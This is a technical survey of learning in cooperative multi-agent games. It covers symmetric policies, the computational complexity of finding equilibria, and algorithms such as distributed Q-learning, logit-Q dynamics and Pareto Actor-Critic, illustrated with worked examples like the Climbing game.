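Designers often give every member of a team the same policy, which makes the search space much smaller and lets the members pool their experience. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) asked what a local optimum guarantees in this case.

In the main example, two self-driving taxis each choose to serve a group going home or a group going to work. The team gets 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. If each taxi independently chooses the work group with probability p, the expected payoff is 1 + 2p(1 − p). This reaches its maximum of 1.5 at p = 1/2, although sending the taxis to different groups would give 2. Neither taxi can improve on 1.5 alone, because when its partner chooses each group with probability 1/2, the chance of serving different groups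 is 1/2 whatever it does.

Their first theorem applies to team games in which each player makes one choice, possibly at random. If swapping certain players leaves the payoffs unchanged, and those players must use the same policy, then any local optimum among such symmetric policies is a Nash equilibrium. A "choice" can be a complete plan for a longer game, so the theorem also covers games with many steps, provided the players randomise over whole plans.

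The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that one player could gain g > 0 by switching to some action. Let that player and the m − 1 others who must share its policy each switch to the action with a small probability δ:

- The chance that exactly one of them switches is about mδ, and the team then gains g on average.
- The chance that two or more switch is at most m²δ²/2, and the team may then lose, but only by a bounded amount.

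For small enough δ, the gain outweighs the loss, so the original policy was not a local optimum.

The same result holds for tabular policies in a symmetric stochastic game. When both players use the same policy, the return has the same slope with respect to each player's policy, so the slope when both make a given change is twice the slope when only one does. If no shared change has a positive slope, no change by one player does either, and the policy is an equilibrium as long as play visits every state.

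A Nash equilibrium need not be a local optimum. Suppose both groups are large and need both taxis, so the team gets 1 if the taxis choose the same group and 0 otherwise. Tossing fair coins is still an equilibrium, but it is now the worst symmetric policy, with an expected payoff of 0.5. In the two-room game, moving with probability 0.051 is also an equilibrium but not a local optimum.

The result also depends on which players must use the same policy. In another of their examples, four robots stand at the corners of a square, each holding food or drink. A group of guests at each corner can reach the robot there and the two next to it. A group is worth 2 if it can get both food and drink, 1 if only drink, and 0 if no drink. If all four robots must use the same policy, their best policy is to hold food with probability √2 − 1, which is worth about 1.66 per group on average. If only opposite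 robots must use the same policy, one pair can hold food and the other drink, and every group gets the full 2.

If the players' payoffs differ from a common payoff by at most ε, the theorem still guarantees that no player can gain more than 2ε by deviating. But the proof requires that a player can shift a little probability onto any single action. Emmons and colleagues point out that a Gaussian policy, which draws a continuous action from a bell curve, cannot do this, so the proof does not apply to it.

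The theorem implies that once a shared policy has reached a local optimum, retraining one member while freezing the rest cannot raise the return. Any improvement requires changing at least two members' policies, and those changes may have to differ.

### When different changes by different players help

The taxis can improve their payoff by making small changes in opposite directions. If one drives to work with probability 1/2 + x and the other with probability 1/2 − x, the payoff is 1.5 + 2x². Emmons and colleagues' second theorem gives the condition for such a change to exist. Outside certain degenerate games, a local optimum among symmetric policies is also a local optimum among all joint policies if and only if it is deterministic.

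A deterministic local optimum may still be worse than the global one. In an example with ten robots, the team gets 1 if all choose action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and 0 otherwise. Robots that share a policy can reach the second outcome only by randomising, and then they reach it at most about 39% of the time. The best shared policy is therefore for all to choose a. No small change to this policy increases the team's expected reward, even if each robot changes its policy differently.

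Degenerate games are the exception because several players may be indifferent at once. Suppose two players each get 1 whenever at least one chooses a, 1 + ε if one chooses b and the other c, and −10 if both choose b or both choose c. The best symmetric policy is deterministic, with both players choosing a. But the expected payoff rises if one player shifts a little probability to b and the other shifts a little to c.

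To find out how common unstable optima are, Emmons and colleagues generated symmetric team games with GAMUT, a standard collection of game generators. The games had 2 to 5 players and 2 to 5 actions, with 100 games of each size and type. For each game, they ran two local search methods, a general-purpose optimiser and the replicator dynamic, 10 times each from random starting points. The replicator dynamic is a model from evolutionary biology in which actions that do better than average become more common. They treated the best of the 20 results as the optimum, since finding the true one is NP-hard.

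| | Random payoffs | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|
| Games whose best symmetric policy is unstable | 36–60% | 0% |
| Single runs that found the best known policy | 30–93% | 24–59% |
| Games in which at least one of 10 runs found it | 87–100% | 90–100% |

The ranges cover the different game sizes. In the coordination games, every outcome in which all players match gives a higher payoff than any other outcome. The best symmetric policy is therefore deterministic and stable, but each matching outcome is a local optimum. Five actions give five such optima, so it is unsurprising that a single run found the best one only 24–33% of the time. Even players with a common interest and a stable best policy can therefore miss it more often than not. Running the search several times helped a great deal in these small games, although the best known policy may not be the global optimum.

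Instability can lower the payoff if the players later adapt separately. Suppose each taxi now values the trip to work slightly more. The best reply to a partner who tosses a coin is then to drive to work, and if both taxis switch at once, the payoff falls from 1.5 to 1. Emmons and colleagues simulated the worst case of this kind in the random games with unstable optima. After tiny changes to the payoffs and one round of simultaneous best replies, the expected payoff fell by 56–90% on average, depending on the size of the game.

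### Why even a poor equilibrium can be hard to find

Finding the best joint policy can be NP-hard or worse. Complexity theorists use different classes of problems to study whether a team can quickly find any equilibrium, because an equilibrium always exists and is easy to check. A problem with both properties cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers doubt.

The complexity class PPAD includes the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. PLS includes problems solvable by repeated discrete improvements, such as switching one player at a time to a better reply, although the number of improvements may be exponential. CLS, short for continuous local search, contains the problems in both classes. A typical example is finding a point where gradient descent on a smooth function stops. A problem is CLS-complete if it is in CLS and every other CLS problem reduces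 to it in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for a CLS-complete problem, and standard cryptographic assumptions imply that none exists.

Ghosh and Hollender (2024), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*, proved that finding a symmetric equilibrium in a two-player symmetric team game is CLS-complete. Finding some equilibrium is easy, because the pair of actions with the largest payoff is always an equilibrium. But the two players' actions usually differ there, as they do when the taxis serve different groups. If A is the payoff table and both players use the probabilities x, the expected payoff is xᵀAx, and the symmetric equilibria are exactly the points where gradient ascent on this payoff can stop. Most of the proof shows that finding such a point is hard even for a quadratic function of a single list of probabilities.

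*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) proves that finding an equilibrium that respects the game's symmetries is CLS-complete in team games with more general symmetries, and that the problem is already hard with five players. Every local optimum among symmetric policies is such an equilibrium, so finding an exact local optimum of a shared policy is at least as hard as finding the equilibrium.

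Removing the symmetry requirement does not help if the game is too large to write out as a table. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) studies players on a network who each have two actions. Each link has a small table that gives the same payoff to the two players it connects, and a player's total payoff is the sum over its links. With 50 players, at most 4,900 numbers describe the game, but a full table would have to cover about 10¹⁵ joint actions.

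Researchers already knew that finding a deterministic equilibrium in these games is PLS-complete. In September 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium is CLS-complete when randomised ones are allowed, which settled a question open since 2011. The result also holds for teams. If every player instead received the total payoff over all links, a player who changed actions would gain or lose exactly as much as before, so the equilibria would be the same.

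The proof starts from the problem of finding a stopping point for a quadratic function, which was already known to be CLS-complete. Such a function can contain squares like x², but the payoffs in a network game cannot, because they are linear in each player's own probability. So the proof replaces x² with xy, where y is meant to be a copy of x, and adds control players. If a control player randomises, the copies agree and give a solution directly. If none does, the control players' actions encode a local optimum of a related discrete problem, which also yields a solution.

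These results concern exact equilibria, or margins ε that are exponentially small in the size of the game. They are consistent with the convergence bounds for gradient learning, because a bound that grows as 1/ε² allows about 10¹⁸ steps when ε is 2⁻³⁰. For the two-player symmetric games, Ghosh and Hollender note that gradient descent runs in polynomial time if ε shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game. A team that accepts such a margin can reach an approximate equilibrium in reasonable time, but that equilibrium may still be as poor as always staying in room one.

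## Learning the team optimum in small games, with proofs

Players who each follow the gradient of their own return may stop at a poor equilibrium, however much data they collect. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) shows that such decentralised methods, in which each player adjusts a separate policy, cannot guarantee global optimality in general. It identifies two separate causes, which are that the players choose independently and that each sees only part of the state.

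Some learning methods provably reach the team optimum by letting players see one another's actions, by having them all run the same program, or by having them try whole policies at random. These methods store a separate value for each state and action, so they suit only small games. They also need play to keep returning to every state. The two-room game has no way back to room one, so the examples below assume that someone resets it now and then, and that the players do not count the reset as part of the game.

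### When players see every action

Q-learning is a standard way for a single player to learn without knowing the rewards or transition probabilities. The player keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves that estimate partway towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. If the player keeps trying every action in every state, and the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the true values.

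Team Q-learning, which Littman introduced in 2001, applies the same rule to joint actions:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

where a and a′ are joint actions and α is the size of the adjustment. Each estimate refers to one joint action, so it does not depend on what the partner usually does. In room one, the estimates converge to 25.3 for staying together, 24.3 for a mismatch and 27 for moving together, even if the players nearly always stay, as long as they keep trying the alternatives.

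The players still have to choose between joint actions that are equally good, such as the red and blue doors. If they know the game, they can settle this by agreeing on an order in advance. But Wang and Sandholm, in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, point out that an agreed order may fail during learning if each player's reward contains its own random noise. The estimates then never tie, and player 1's may be higher for the red door while player 2's are higher for the blue one.

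Their method, optimal adaptive learning, deals with this by having the players replace the estimated values in each state with a "virtual game" that pays 1 for every joint action that looks optimal and 0 for the rest. They illustrate it with three players who each have three actions. The team gets 10 if all three choose the same action, 5 if all choose different ones, and −20 if exactly two match. The six outcomes that pay 5 are equilibria, because any player who deviates alone lowers the team's payoff from 5 to −20. In the virtual game these outcomes pay 0, and so does every outcome that one player could reach from them. A player therefore loses nothing by switching, and two switches are enough to make all three match.

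To choose actions in the virtual game, each player looks at a random sample of recent joint actions in the current state and picks a best reply to what the others did. Players can still miscoordinate when some optimal joint actions differ in only one player's action. Suppose two players get 1 unless both choose action 2. If both are choosing action 1, either could switch without loss, but if both switch at once they get 0. Wang and Sandholm therefore add a bias: if a player's sample includes an optimal joint action and the others have consistently played their parts of one, the player repeats its own part of the most recent optimal joint action.

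The players treat a joint action as optimal if its estimated value is within a small tolerance of the best, and they shrink the tolerance as they gather data. If N is the number of times they have tried the least-tried joint action, the estimation error is at most proportional to √(log log N / N). The tolerance must shrink more slowly than this, for example as N^(−1/4). Eventually every optimal joint action falls within the tolerance and every other one falls outside it, so all the players construct the same virtual game. Wang and Sandholm proved that the players then converge to an optimal equilibrium with probability 1 in any team game, but their theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

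### When players run the same program

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2003), in *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently*, give a bound on the learning time. They use R-max, a single-agent algorithm that they had published earlier, and treat the joint action as the agent's action:

1. At first, assume that every joint action in every state leads to an imaginary state that pays the maximum reward forever.
2. Compute the best plan under these assumptions and follow it.
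3. Once a joint action has enough trials in a state, replace the assumption with the observed reward and transition frequencies, and plan again.

The assumptions make untried joint actions attractive, so the players try them. In the two-room game, they would soon try moving together even if they had started by staying.

R-max is deterministic, so players with the same history and the same numbering of players and actions all compute the same joint action, and each plays its own part. The players don't need to see one another's actions, because each can work out what the others did. Their rewards must be identical, though, since separate noise in each player's rewards would make their models differ.

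The method also works without an agreed numbering. For each trial period, each player picks a random order of the players and runs R-max. After several trials, each player returns to the order that gave the best average reward. Two players pick the same order half the time, so six trials keep the risk of failure in this stage below 2.5%. If the players don't know how many actions the others have, they can try every possibility up to a shared limit.

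Brafman and Tennenholtz measure performance by average reward per step and assume that every state stays reachable under any fixed deterministic joint policy. Players then get close to the best average reward in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the game, the required accuracy and the time an optimal policy takes to approach its long-run average. But the constants are so large that the proof requires about 14 billion trials of a joint action before the players treat it as known when there are two states, the maximum reward is 3, the error is 0.1 and an optimal policy needs ten steps to approach its average.

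A game with one state and fixed rewards has a much simpler solution. The players choose at random for a while, and each then repeats the action it took on the first step that gave the highest reward. With five actions each, the players miss the best pair of actions in 125 random steps only 0.6% of the time. This also solves the problem of the two doors, because both players remember the same step.

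### Keeping only the good news

An independent learner can't see the other agents' actions and has no shared program that predicts them. If it uses ordinary Q-learning, its estimate for moving in room one averages over the times its partner moved and the times its partner stayed, so moving looks bad if the partner nearly always stays.

Lauer and Riedmiller's distributed Q-learning, from 2000, avoids this by never lowering an estimate:

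Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← max{ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), r + γ max over aᵢ′ of Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′) }.

The estimates start low, and a player ignores any disappointing result because it attributes the result to its partner's experiments. After the players have learned the value of room two, moving together a single time raises each player's estimate for moving to 27, and failed attempts never lower it. The estimate for staying reaches only 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3, so both players learn to move.

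*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the method learns the same values as a central learner if rewards and transitions are deterministic. To break ties, each player also stores its current best action in each state and replaces it only when a new action raises the best value found there. Because the players share a reward, their best values rise at the same moments, so the actions they store belong to the same joint action.

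Random rewards undermine the method because a player cannot tell whether a high reward came from luck or from its partner's action. Suppose staying together in room one gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, which still averages 1. After one lucky step, each player treats 10 as the reward for staying, and its estimate of the return from staying rises towards 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Both players then stay forever for an average return of 10, although moving would give them 27. Random transitions cause the same kind of error.

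A less extreme kind of optimism has a similar limitation. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the maximum over the partners' actions with an average that gives exponentially more weight to higher returns, but its decentralised learning rule assumes deterministic transitions. If an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10 with equal probability, its discounted value is 4.5. Averaging over sampled outcomes with a weight of e^(0.5 × return) would value it at about 7.6, because the exponential also gives more weight to lucky transitions.

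### Freezing policies and comparing scores

Yongacoglu and colleagues give what they believe is the first proof that independent learners can reach the team optimum when transitions are random. Their method suits systems in which every player can observe the state but not the other players' actions. One example they cite is a surface that moves small objects with jets of air. An overhead camera sends the object's position to every valve's controller, but the controllers don't share their actions.

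Play is divided into long phases, which start and end at the same time for all players. In each phase, a player does the following:

1. It follows one deterministic policy throughout, apart from an occasional random action to gather information.
2. It runs Q-learning on its own actions. The other players' policies are also frozen, so it faces an ordinary Markov decision process and its estimates can converge.
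3. At the end of the phase, it computes a score by adding up, over all states, its estimate for the action that its policy chooses there.
4. It compares this score with its best score in the last W phases, minus a small tolerance. This is its aspiration level.
5. If the score reaches the level, the player is satisfied. With a small probability η it picks a new policy completely at random, and otherwise it keeps its policy or moves towards a best reply.
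6. If the score falls short, the player picks a random policy with a much larger probability κ. Otherwise it follows any update rule chosen in advance, such as best replies with inertia.

It then resets its estimates and begins the next phase.

The method relies on the fact that in a common-interest game, a player's own score shows whether the joint policy is team-optimal. Assume that the estimates are exact, and consider a joint policy that is not team-optimal. There are two cases:

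- If the player's policy is a best reply, its score equals its total return over all starting states. The definition of common interest makes this strictly lower than the total under a team-optimal policy.
- If the player's policy is not a best reply, its score is strictly lower than the total return from switching to one. That switch would produce another joint policy, whose total cannot exceed the team optimum.

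In both cases, the score is below that of a team-optimal policy. In the two-room game, a player scores 57 when both move (27 for room one plus 30 for room two) and 40 when both stay. When only one moves, that player scores 39 and its partner scores 54.3, because the estimate for staying assumes that the player will move at the next step.

The argument fails without a common interest. For example, if the rewards in room two are (3, 10/9), player 2 is indifferent between the rooms, so it can be satisfied in room one and rarely experiment, although player 1 would gain by leaving.

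Each player compares its score only with its scores from recent phases because the estimates are noisy. If it compared its score with its best ever, one overestimate could leave it dissatisfied forever. A limited window lets the player forget such errors. But if the players have not found the optimum within the window, they may become satisfied with a worse joint policy, so even satisfied players must sometimes experiment.

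### How much time the players spend at the optimum

Yongacoglu and colleagues derive a bound by first studying an idealised process in which the players know exactly when their joint policy is team-optimal and what their best replies are. Let μ be the long-run share of phases the players spend at the optimum.

If player i experiments with probability ηᵢ when satisfied, the players leave the optimum with probability at most L = η₁ + … + ηₙ, because they stay unless someone experiments. From any other joint policy, they can jump straight to a particular team-optimal one if everyone experiments and happens to pick the right policy. With |Πᵢ| deterministic policies available to player i, this has probability

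J = (κ₁/|Π₁|) × … × (κₙ/|Πₙ|).

The players are at the optimum in the next phase if they are there now and stay, or if they are elsewhere and jump to it. In the long run, the share does not change from one phase to the next, so

μ ≥ μ(1 − L) + (1 − μ)J, which rearranges to μ ≥ J/(J + L).

With two players, four policies each, κ = 0.5 and η = 0.001, J is (0.5/4)² = 1/64 and L is 0.002. The players therefore spend at least about 89% of phases at the optimum.

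With ten such players, J falls to about one in a billion, and the same rates guarantee only about one phase in ten million. To guarantee 90% of phases, each satisfied player would have to experiment with probability of about one in 100 billion. Even then, the bound on the average wait to find the optimum would be about a billion phases.

The true share can be much higher, because the bound includes only one way of reaching the optimum, in which all players jump at once to a single joint policy. It leaves out best replies, players who already have the right policy, and cases with several optimal policies. In the two-room game, each player has four deterministic policies, but only the choice in room one matters, so half of a player's random choices are good enough. This raises J to 1/16 and halves the chance of leaving the optimum, which raises the guarantee from 89% to about 98%.

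Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that the actual algorithm's long-run probability of being at the optimum can be made as close to 1 as desired in any common-interest game where some sequence of joint actions can lead from each state to every other. Satisfied players must experiment rarely enough, and the window and phases must be long enough. The proof's requirements are impractical. For two players with four policies each and η = 0.001, its formula gives a window of more than 280 million phases.

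They also prove a stronger result for a version in which each player has a fixed aspiration level and evaluates its policy by its actual return. If team-optimal joint policies satisfy every player and other joint policies satisfy none, the players converge to a team-optimal policy with probability 1, provided that the phases are long enough and satisfied players' experimentation dies out fast enough.

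The right aspiration levels may be hard to know in advance. In the earlier three-by-three game, where best replies can cycle forever, only the best cell, which gives each player 20, satisfies both players if each aspires to 18 per step. If both aspire only to 12, a cell that gives them 15 and 13 also satisfies both, and they may settle there.

### The simulation

Yongacoglu and colleagues tested four versions of the method on a team game with two players, two states and two actions. If both players choose the action with the same number as the current state, the game moves to the good state with probability 0.95. Otherwise, it moves to the bad state with probability 0.95. In the bad state, the players can receive a reward of −10 and probably stay there, or receive −13 and probably leave. The discount factor is 0.8. Matching the state is the only team-optimal policy, but there are three other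 deterministic equilibria: both players always choose action 1, both always choose action 2, or both always choose the action that doesn't match the state.

The table gives the share of time the players spent at the optimum for four values of η. In the versions without best replies, players change policy only by experimenting at random.

| Version | Steps per phase | κ | η = 0.05 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.005 | η = 0.001 |
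|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: adaptive level, best replies | 10,000 | η + 0.1 | 63.8% | 90.2% | 92.2% | 97.2% |
| B: adaptive level, no best replies | 5,000 | 1 | 43.2% | 77.6% | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| C: fixed level, best replies | 7,500 | η + 0.2 | 64.8% | 90.8% | 96.0% | 98.4% |
| D: fixed level, no best replies | 7,500 | η + 0.2 | 24.2% | 56.4% | 72.0% | 91.4% |

The method worked here with windows of 30 phases in version A and 50 in version B, millions of times shorter than the proof requires.

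Version B is simple enough to compare exactly with the idealised process. Dissatisfied players pick completely new policies in every phase, so they have a 1/16 chance of finding the optimum each time. Satisfied players leave the optimum only if at least one of them experiments and picks a different policy. With perfect information, the players would spend 45.9%, 80.7%, 89.3% and 97.7% of phases at the optimum for the four values of η. The simulated figures are two or three percentage points lower, which suggests that estimation errors have little effect in this game.

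The general bound is conservative for Version D. At the lowest η, it guarantees only that the idealised process spends at least about 56% of its time at the optimum, but the players spent 91.4% of their time there.

The same calculation shows why the method suits only small games. Version B needs an average of 16 phases, or 80,000 steps, to find the best of 16 joint policies. With ten states instead of two, each player would have 1,024 policies, and the search would take about 5 billion steps.

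### Logit-Q dynamics

If players can see one another's actions, they can improve their joint action one player at a time without searching through whole policies. Donmez, Unlu and Sayin (2023), in *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams*, combine Q-learning with log-linear learning, a rule in which players usually choose good replies but sometimes choose worse ones. At each step:

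1. The players recall the last joint action they took in the current state.
2. One player, picked at random, may revise its part. It chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the estimated value of the resulting joint action and τ is a positive number called the temperature.
3. The other players repeat their previous actions in that state.
4. All the players update the estimate for the joint action they took. To value the next state, they use either the average of their past joint actions there or only the most frequent one.

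If the estimates stayed fixed, the share of visits to state s on which the players chose joint action a would approach a value proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/τ). When two joint actions a and b differ only in one player's action, the probability of switching from a to b is proportional to e^(Q(s, b)/τ), and the probability of switching back is proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/τ), with the same constant. If the shares are proportional to e^(Q/τ), switches in the two directions balance and the shares stay the same. The best joint action therefore ends up with the largest share, wherever the players start.

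In room one, the value is 27 if both players move, 25.3 if both stay and 24.3 if they mismatch. At a temperature of 0.5, the players in the long run move together on about 96% of visits and stay together on about 3%. At 0.1, they move together almost every time in the long run, but players who start by staying would need about 44,000 visits on average to switch to moving, compared with fewer than 20 at 0.5. To switch, one player must first choose a mismatch, which lowers the value by 1, and a low temperature makes such choices rare.

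In practice the estimates change as the players learn. Donmez and colleagues make the updates to the estimates shrink quickly enough that the players' behaviour can keep up with them. They prove that if every state remains reachable under any deterministic policy, the estimates converge to within

γτ log|A| / (1 − γ)

of the team-optimal values with probability 1, where |A| is the number of joint actions. This is for the version that averages past play. The version that uses the most frequent joint action has no error in the limit. If players decide independently whether to revise instead of taking turns, both versions have an additional error, which disappears as the probability of revising goes to zero.

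The error bounds can be very loose. With four joint actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.1, the bound is about 1.25 on the error in the estimates and about 26 on the lost return. In the two-room game, 26 is nearly the full value of moving, yet once the estimates settle, the players would choose something other than moving less than once in ten million visits.

*Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (Unlu and Sayin, 2023) studies an episodic version that holds the estimates fixed during each episode and makes each episode longer than the last. It assumes that the players know the rewards and transition probabilities. In a random game with five states and five players, each with five actions (3,125 joint actions per state), the estimated values converged to the optimum or close to it in all 20 runs, and a run took about a minute on a laptop.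 Donmez and colleagues simulated a smaller game with unknown transitions, three states, and three players with two actions each. All four versions approached the optimum within a million steps, even though the players started with different estimates, a case the theorem does not cover.

The main guarantee for logit-Q covers teams but not every common-interest game. In a one-state potential game, log-linear learning favours the joint action with the highest potential, and in the Stag Hunt that means both players hunt hares. At a temperature of 0.2, they would do so about 99% of the time and earn 2 each instead of 4. Yongacoglu and colleagues' method would lead them to the stag, because a player who hunts hares eventually finds that its score is below the best it has seen.

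More recent work continues both approaches. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) studies how players can learn optimal equilibria when the feedback is a single bit. An earlier method for repeated games used a similarly simple signal, a "mood" that was either content or discontent, and in the long run it maximised the sum of the players' payoffs. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) studies players who test and revise their beliefs about their opponents' behaviour, and applies this method to repeated games to explain how learning algorithms can settle into lasting collusion.

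## Training neural networks to reach the team optimum

Storing a separate value for every state and action is impractical in large games, such as video games or the control of a pair of robot hands. Researchers use neural networks for these games because a network can estimate values and action probabilities for states it has never encountered. The players usually share observations and actions during training, but afterward each player must act on its own observations. The common training methods do not guarantee that the players reach the team optimum, and can miss it even in a game with nine outcomes.

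### The Climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the Climbing game, a team game with one state. Both players receive the payoff in the table.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Player 1: C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

In the only two deterministic equilibria, both players choose A, which pays 11, or both choose B, which pays 7. At the start of training, each player's partner acts almost at random. The next table gives each action's average payoff when the partner picks all three actions equally often, and its payoff when the partner picks the best response.

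| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1, average** | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
| **Player 1, best case** | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| **Player 2, average** | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| **Player 2, best case** | 11 | 7 | 5 |

Action A is part of the best outcome, but on average it does much worse than C for both players. This problem is called relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, describe it as players preferring a suboptimal equilibrium because each player's action in that equilibrium does better against arbitrary partner actions.

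They add that this failure requires at least three actions per player. In a symmetric team with only two actions per player, the better equilibrium is always risk-dominant. Without symmetry, the mismatch payoffs still cancel when we add both players' average gains from choosing the better equilibrium's action, so at least one player favours that action from the start.

In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, the learners first settled on both playing C, for a payoff of 5. Player 2 then found that switching to B raised the payoff to 6. Player 1 switched to B as well, raising it to 7, and they stayed there. If player 2 mixes only A and B, A is player 1's best choice only when player 2 picks A more than 77% of the time.

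Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with learners that saw their partner's actions and estimated a value for every joint action. The latter did only slightly better, because they still chose their own actions by averaging those values over the partner's past behaviour.

Claus and Boutilier also tried optimistic exploration, in which players rate each action by the highest reward it could bring. They used the Penalty game, where two joint actions give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and players incur a penalty if they choose actions from different good pairs. Pure optimism did badly because each player rated both good actions at 10 and could not tell which one its partner would choose. When players weighted the highest reward by how likely the partner was to choose the matching action, they reached 10 every time in a preliminary test with a penalty of 10.

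### Building the joint value from individual values

Value decomposition is a popular way to train a team whose players must later act separately. The network computes the value of a joint action from individual values Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), one for each player, which are all trained on the shared reward. After training, each player i picks the action with the highest Qᵢ. This works only if those separate choices together form the joint action with the highest joint value, a condition called individual-global-max.

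Three well-known methods meet this condition in different ways:

- VDN (value-decomposition networks) adds up the individual values.
- QMIX combines them with any function that never falls when an individual value rises.
- QPLEX uses a more flexible structure that can represent every joint value function compatible with the condition.

The first two cannot represent some simple games. *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard example in which two players each have three actions. They get 8 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

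In an additive form, switching from A to B must change the value by the same amount whatever the partner does. Here the switch lowers the value by 20 if the partner chooses A and raises it by 12 otherwise. A monotone form, such as QMIX's, allows the size of the change to vary but not its direction, so it cannot represent this game either. The table shows the least-squares fits when all nine outcomes appear equally often in the data.

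| | True payoff | Additive fit | Monotone fit, A ranked last | Monotone fit, A ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose A** | 8 | −6.2 | −8 | 8 |
| **One chooses A** | −12 | −4.9 | −8 | −6 |
| **Neither chooses A** | 0 | −3.6 | 0 | −6 |
| **Total squared error** | | 455 | 320 | 288 |

With the additive fit, both players avoid A and earn 0 instead of 8. An additive fit to evenly sampled data ranks each player's actions by their average payoffs, so it reproduces relative overgeneralisation exactly. In the Climbing game, it would lead both players to choose C.

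The monotone form has two local optima here. The fit that ranks A first has the smaller error and leads to the right joint action, but small improvements alone cannot reach it from the other fit. Early training on random play lowers A's individual value, because A has the lowest average payoff, and so favours the other fit, which earns 0.

QPLEX can represent this game, but training may still not find the right values. Ye and colleagues prove that for any decomposition as flexible as QPLEX, there are tasks and starting parameters from which gradient descent converges to a suboptimal policy. The parameters have to satisfy individual-global-max at every step, which can prevent gradient descent from reaching the optimum. However, in experiments by Christianos and colleagues, QPLEX found the best outcome of the two-player Climbing game.

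### Assuming that partners will do their part

Pareto Actor-Critic, which Christianos and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the average over partners' actions with the best case. It has two kinds of network: an actor, which gives a player's action probabilities, and a critic, which estimates the return. Training repeats four steps:

1. The players act with their current policies and record what happens.
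2. The critic learns to estimate the value of each joint action.
3. For each of its own actions, a player finds the partners' actions that would give it the highest value.
4. The actor makes actions more likely if they do well under that assumption.

In the Climbing game, player 1 therefore compares 11, 7 and 6 instead of −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, and learns to choose A regardless of what its partner currently does.

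Distributed Q-learning is also optimistic, but it can attribute a high reward to a partner's good choice when the reward was due to chance. Pareto Actor-Critic avoids this error while still assuming that partners will choose well, because its critic takes the joint action as input and averages the rewards that follow it.

The assumption about partners is sound only when the players agree on the best outcome. In the battle of the sexes, the opera fan would assume that the football fan will come to the opera, and the football fan would assume that the opera fan will come to the football game. They would go to different places and each get 0.

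Maximising over partners' actions in each state can also fail when team members have different information. Suppose the critic in Garrido-Merchán's rescue game, with a penalty of 20 for splitting up, is given the victim's location. It would compute values as if each rescuer's partner made the best choice for that location, so following the private signal would be valued at 6. But the partner does not know the location either, so following the signals earns −0.4, less than always choosing a fixed door. Maximising over policies that the partners could carry out would favour the fixed door.

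Christianos and colleagues compared the method with seven others, using five training runs for each. The baselines included VDN, QMIX, QPLEX and MAPPO, a multi-agent version of the policy-gradient method PPO (proximal policy optimisation). These experiments are no longer recent, but few later ones test relative overgeneralisation as directly.

- **Matrix games.** Only Pareto Actor-Critic found the best outcome in the Penalty game and in both the two-player and three-player Climbing games. MAPPO succeeded in the Penalty game, although a risky action there averages −30 against a random partner and the safe one about 0.67. A poor average therefore makes failure likely without making it certain.
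- **Foraging.** Two players get 1 if they collect food together, and a failed attempt costs 0.6. Trying is worthwhile only if the partner also tries more than 37.5% of the time, while an untrained partner with five actions tries about 20% of the time. Only Pareto Actor-Critic and its approximate version earned significantly more than zero. With three players, Pareto Actor-Critic came close to the maximum of 1, while MAPPO reached about 0.6.
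- **Pushing a boulder.** Two players get 0.1 each time they push together and lose 0.1 for pushing alone. Pareto Actor-Critic earned the most, but its returns were negative for the first half of training because the players kept attempting joint pushes that failed.
- **Two-by-two games.** It solved all 21 no-conflict games in every run. Independent Q-learning and a standard actor-critic method each failed to solve three of them consistently. Fifteen of the 21 have only one equilibrium, so they are not a hard test.

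In the Penalty game, the method values both good actions at 10, so its objective gives the two players no reason to pick matching ones. Players using a Q-learning method that makes the same assumption about partners often chose mismatched actions and received the penalty of 100. Christianos and colleagues credit the policy network for their method's better coordination, but they do not prove that it will always coordinate the players. Their theoretical argument shows that updates improve the value a player would get if its partners cooperated, which can differ from the value it actually gets.

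The main drawback is the amount of computation. With five actions per player, the critic must compare 5 partner actions for a team of two and nearly 2 million combinations for a team of ten. The approximate version uses a sum of individual and pairwise values instead. It ran with seven and nine players in StarCraft battles, but those tasks had no penalty for failed coordination. In the three-player Climbing game, where the payoff depends on all three actions at once, it converged to a suboptimal equilibrium.

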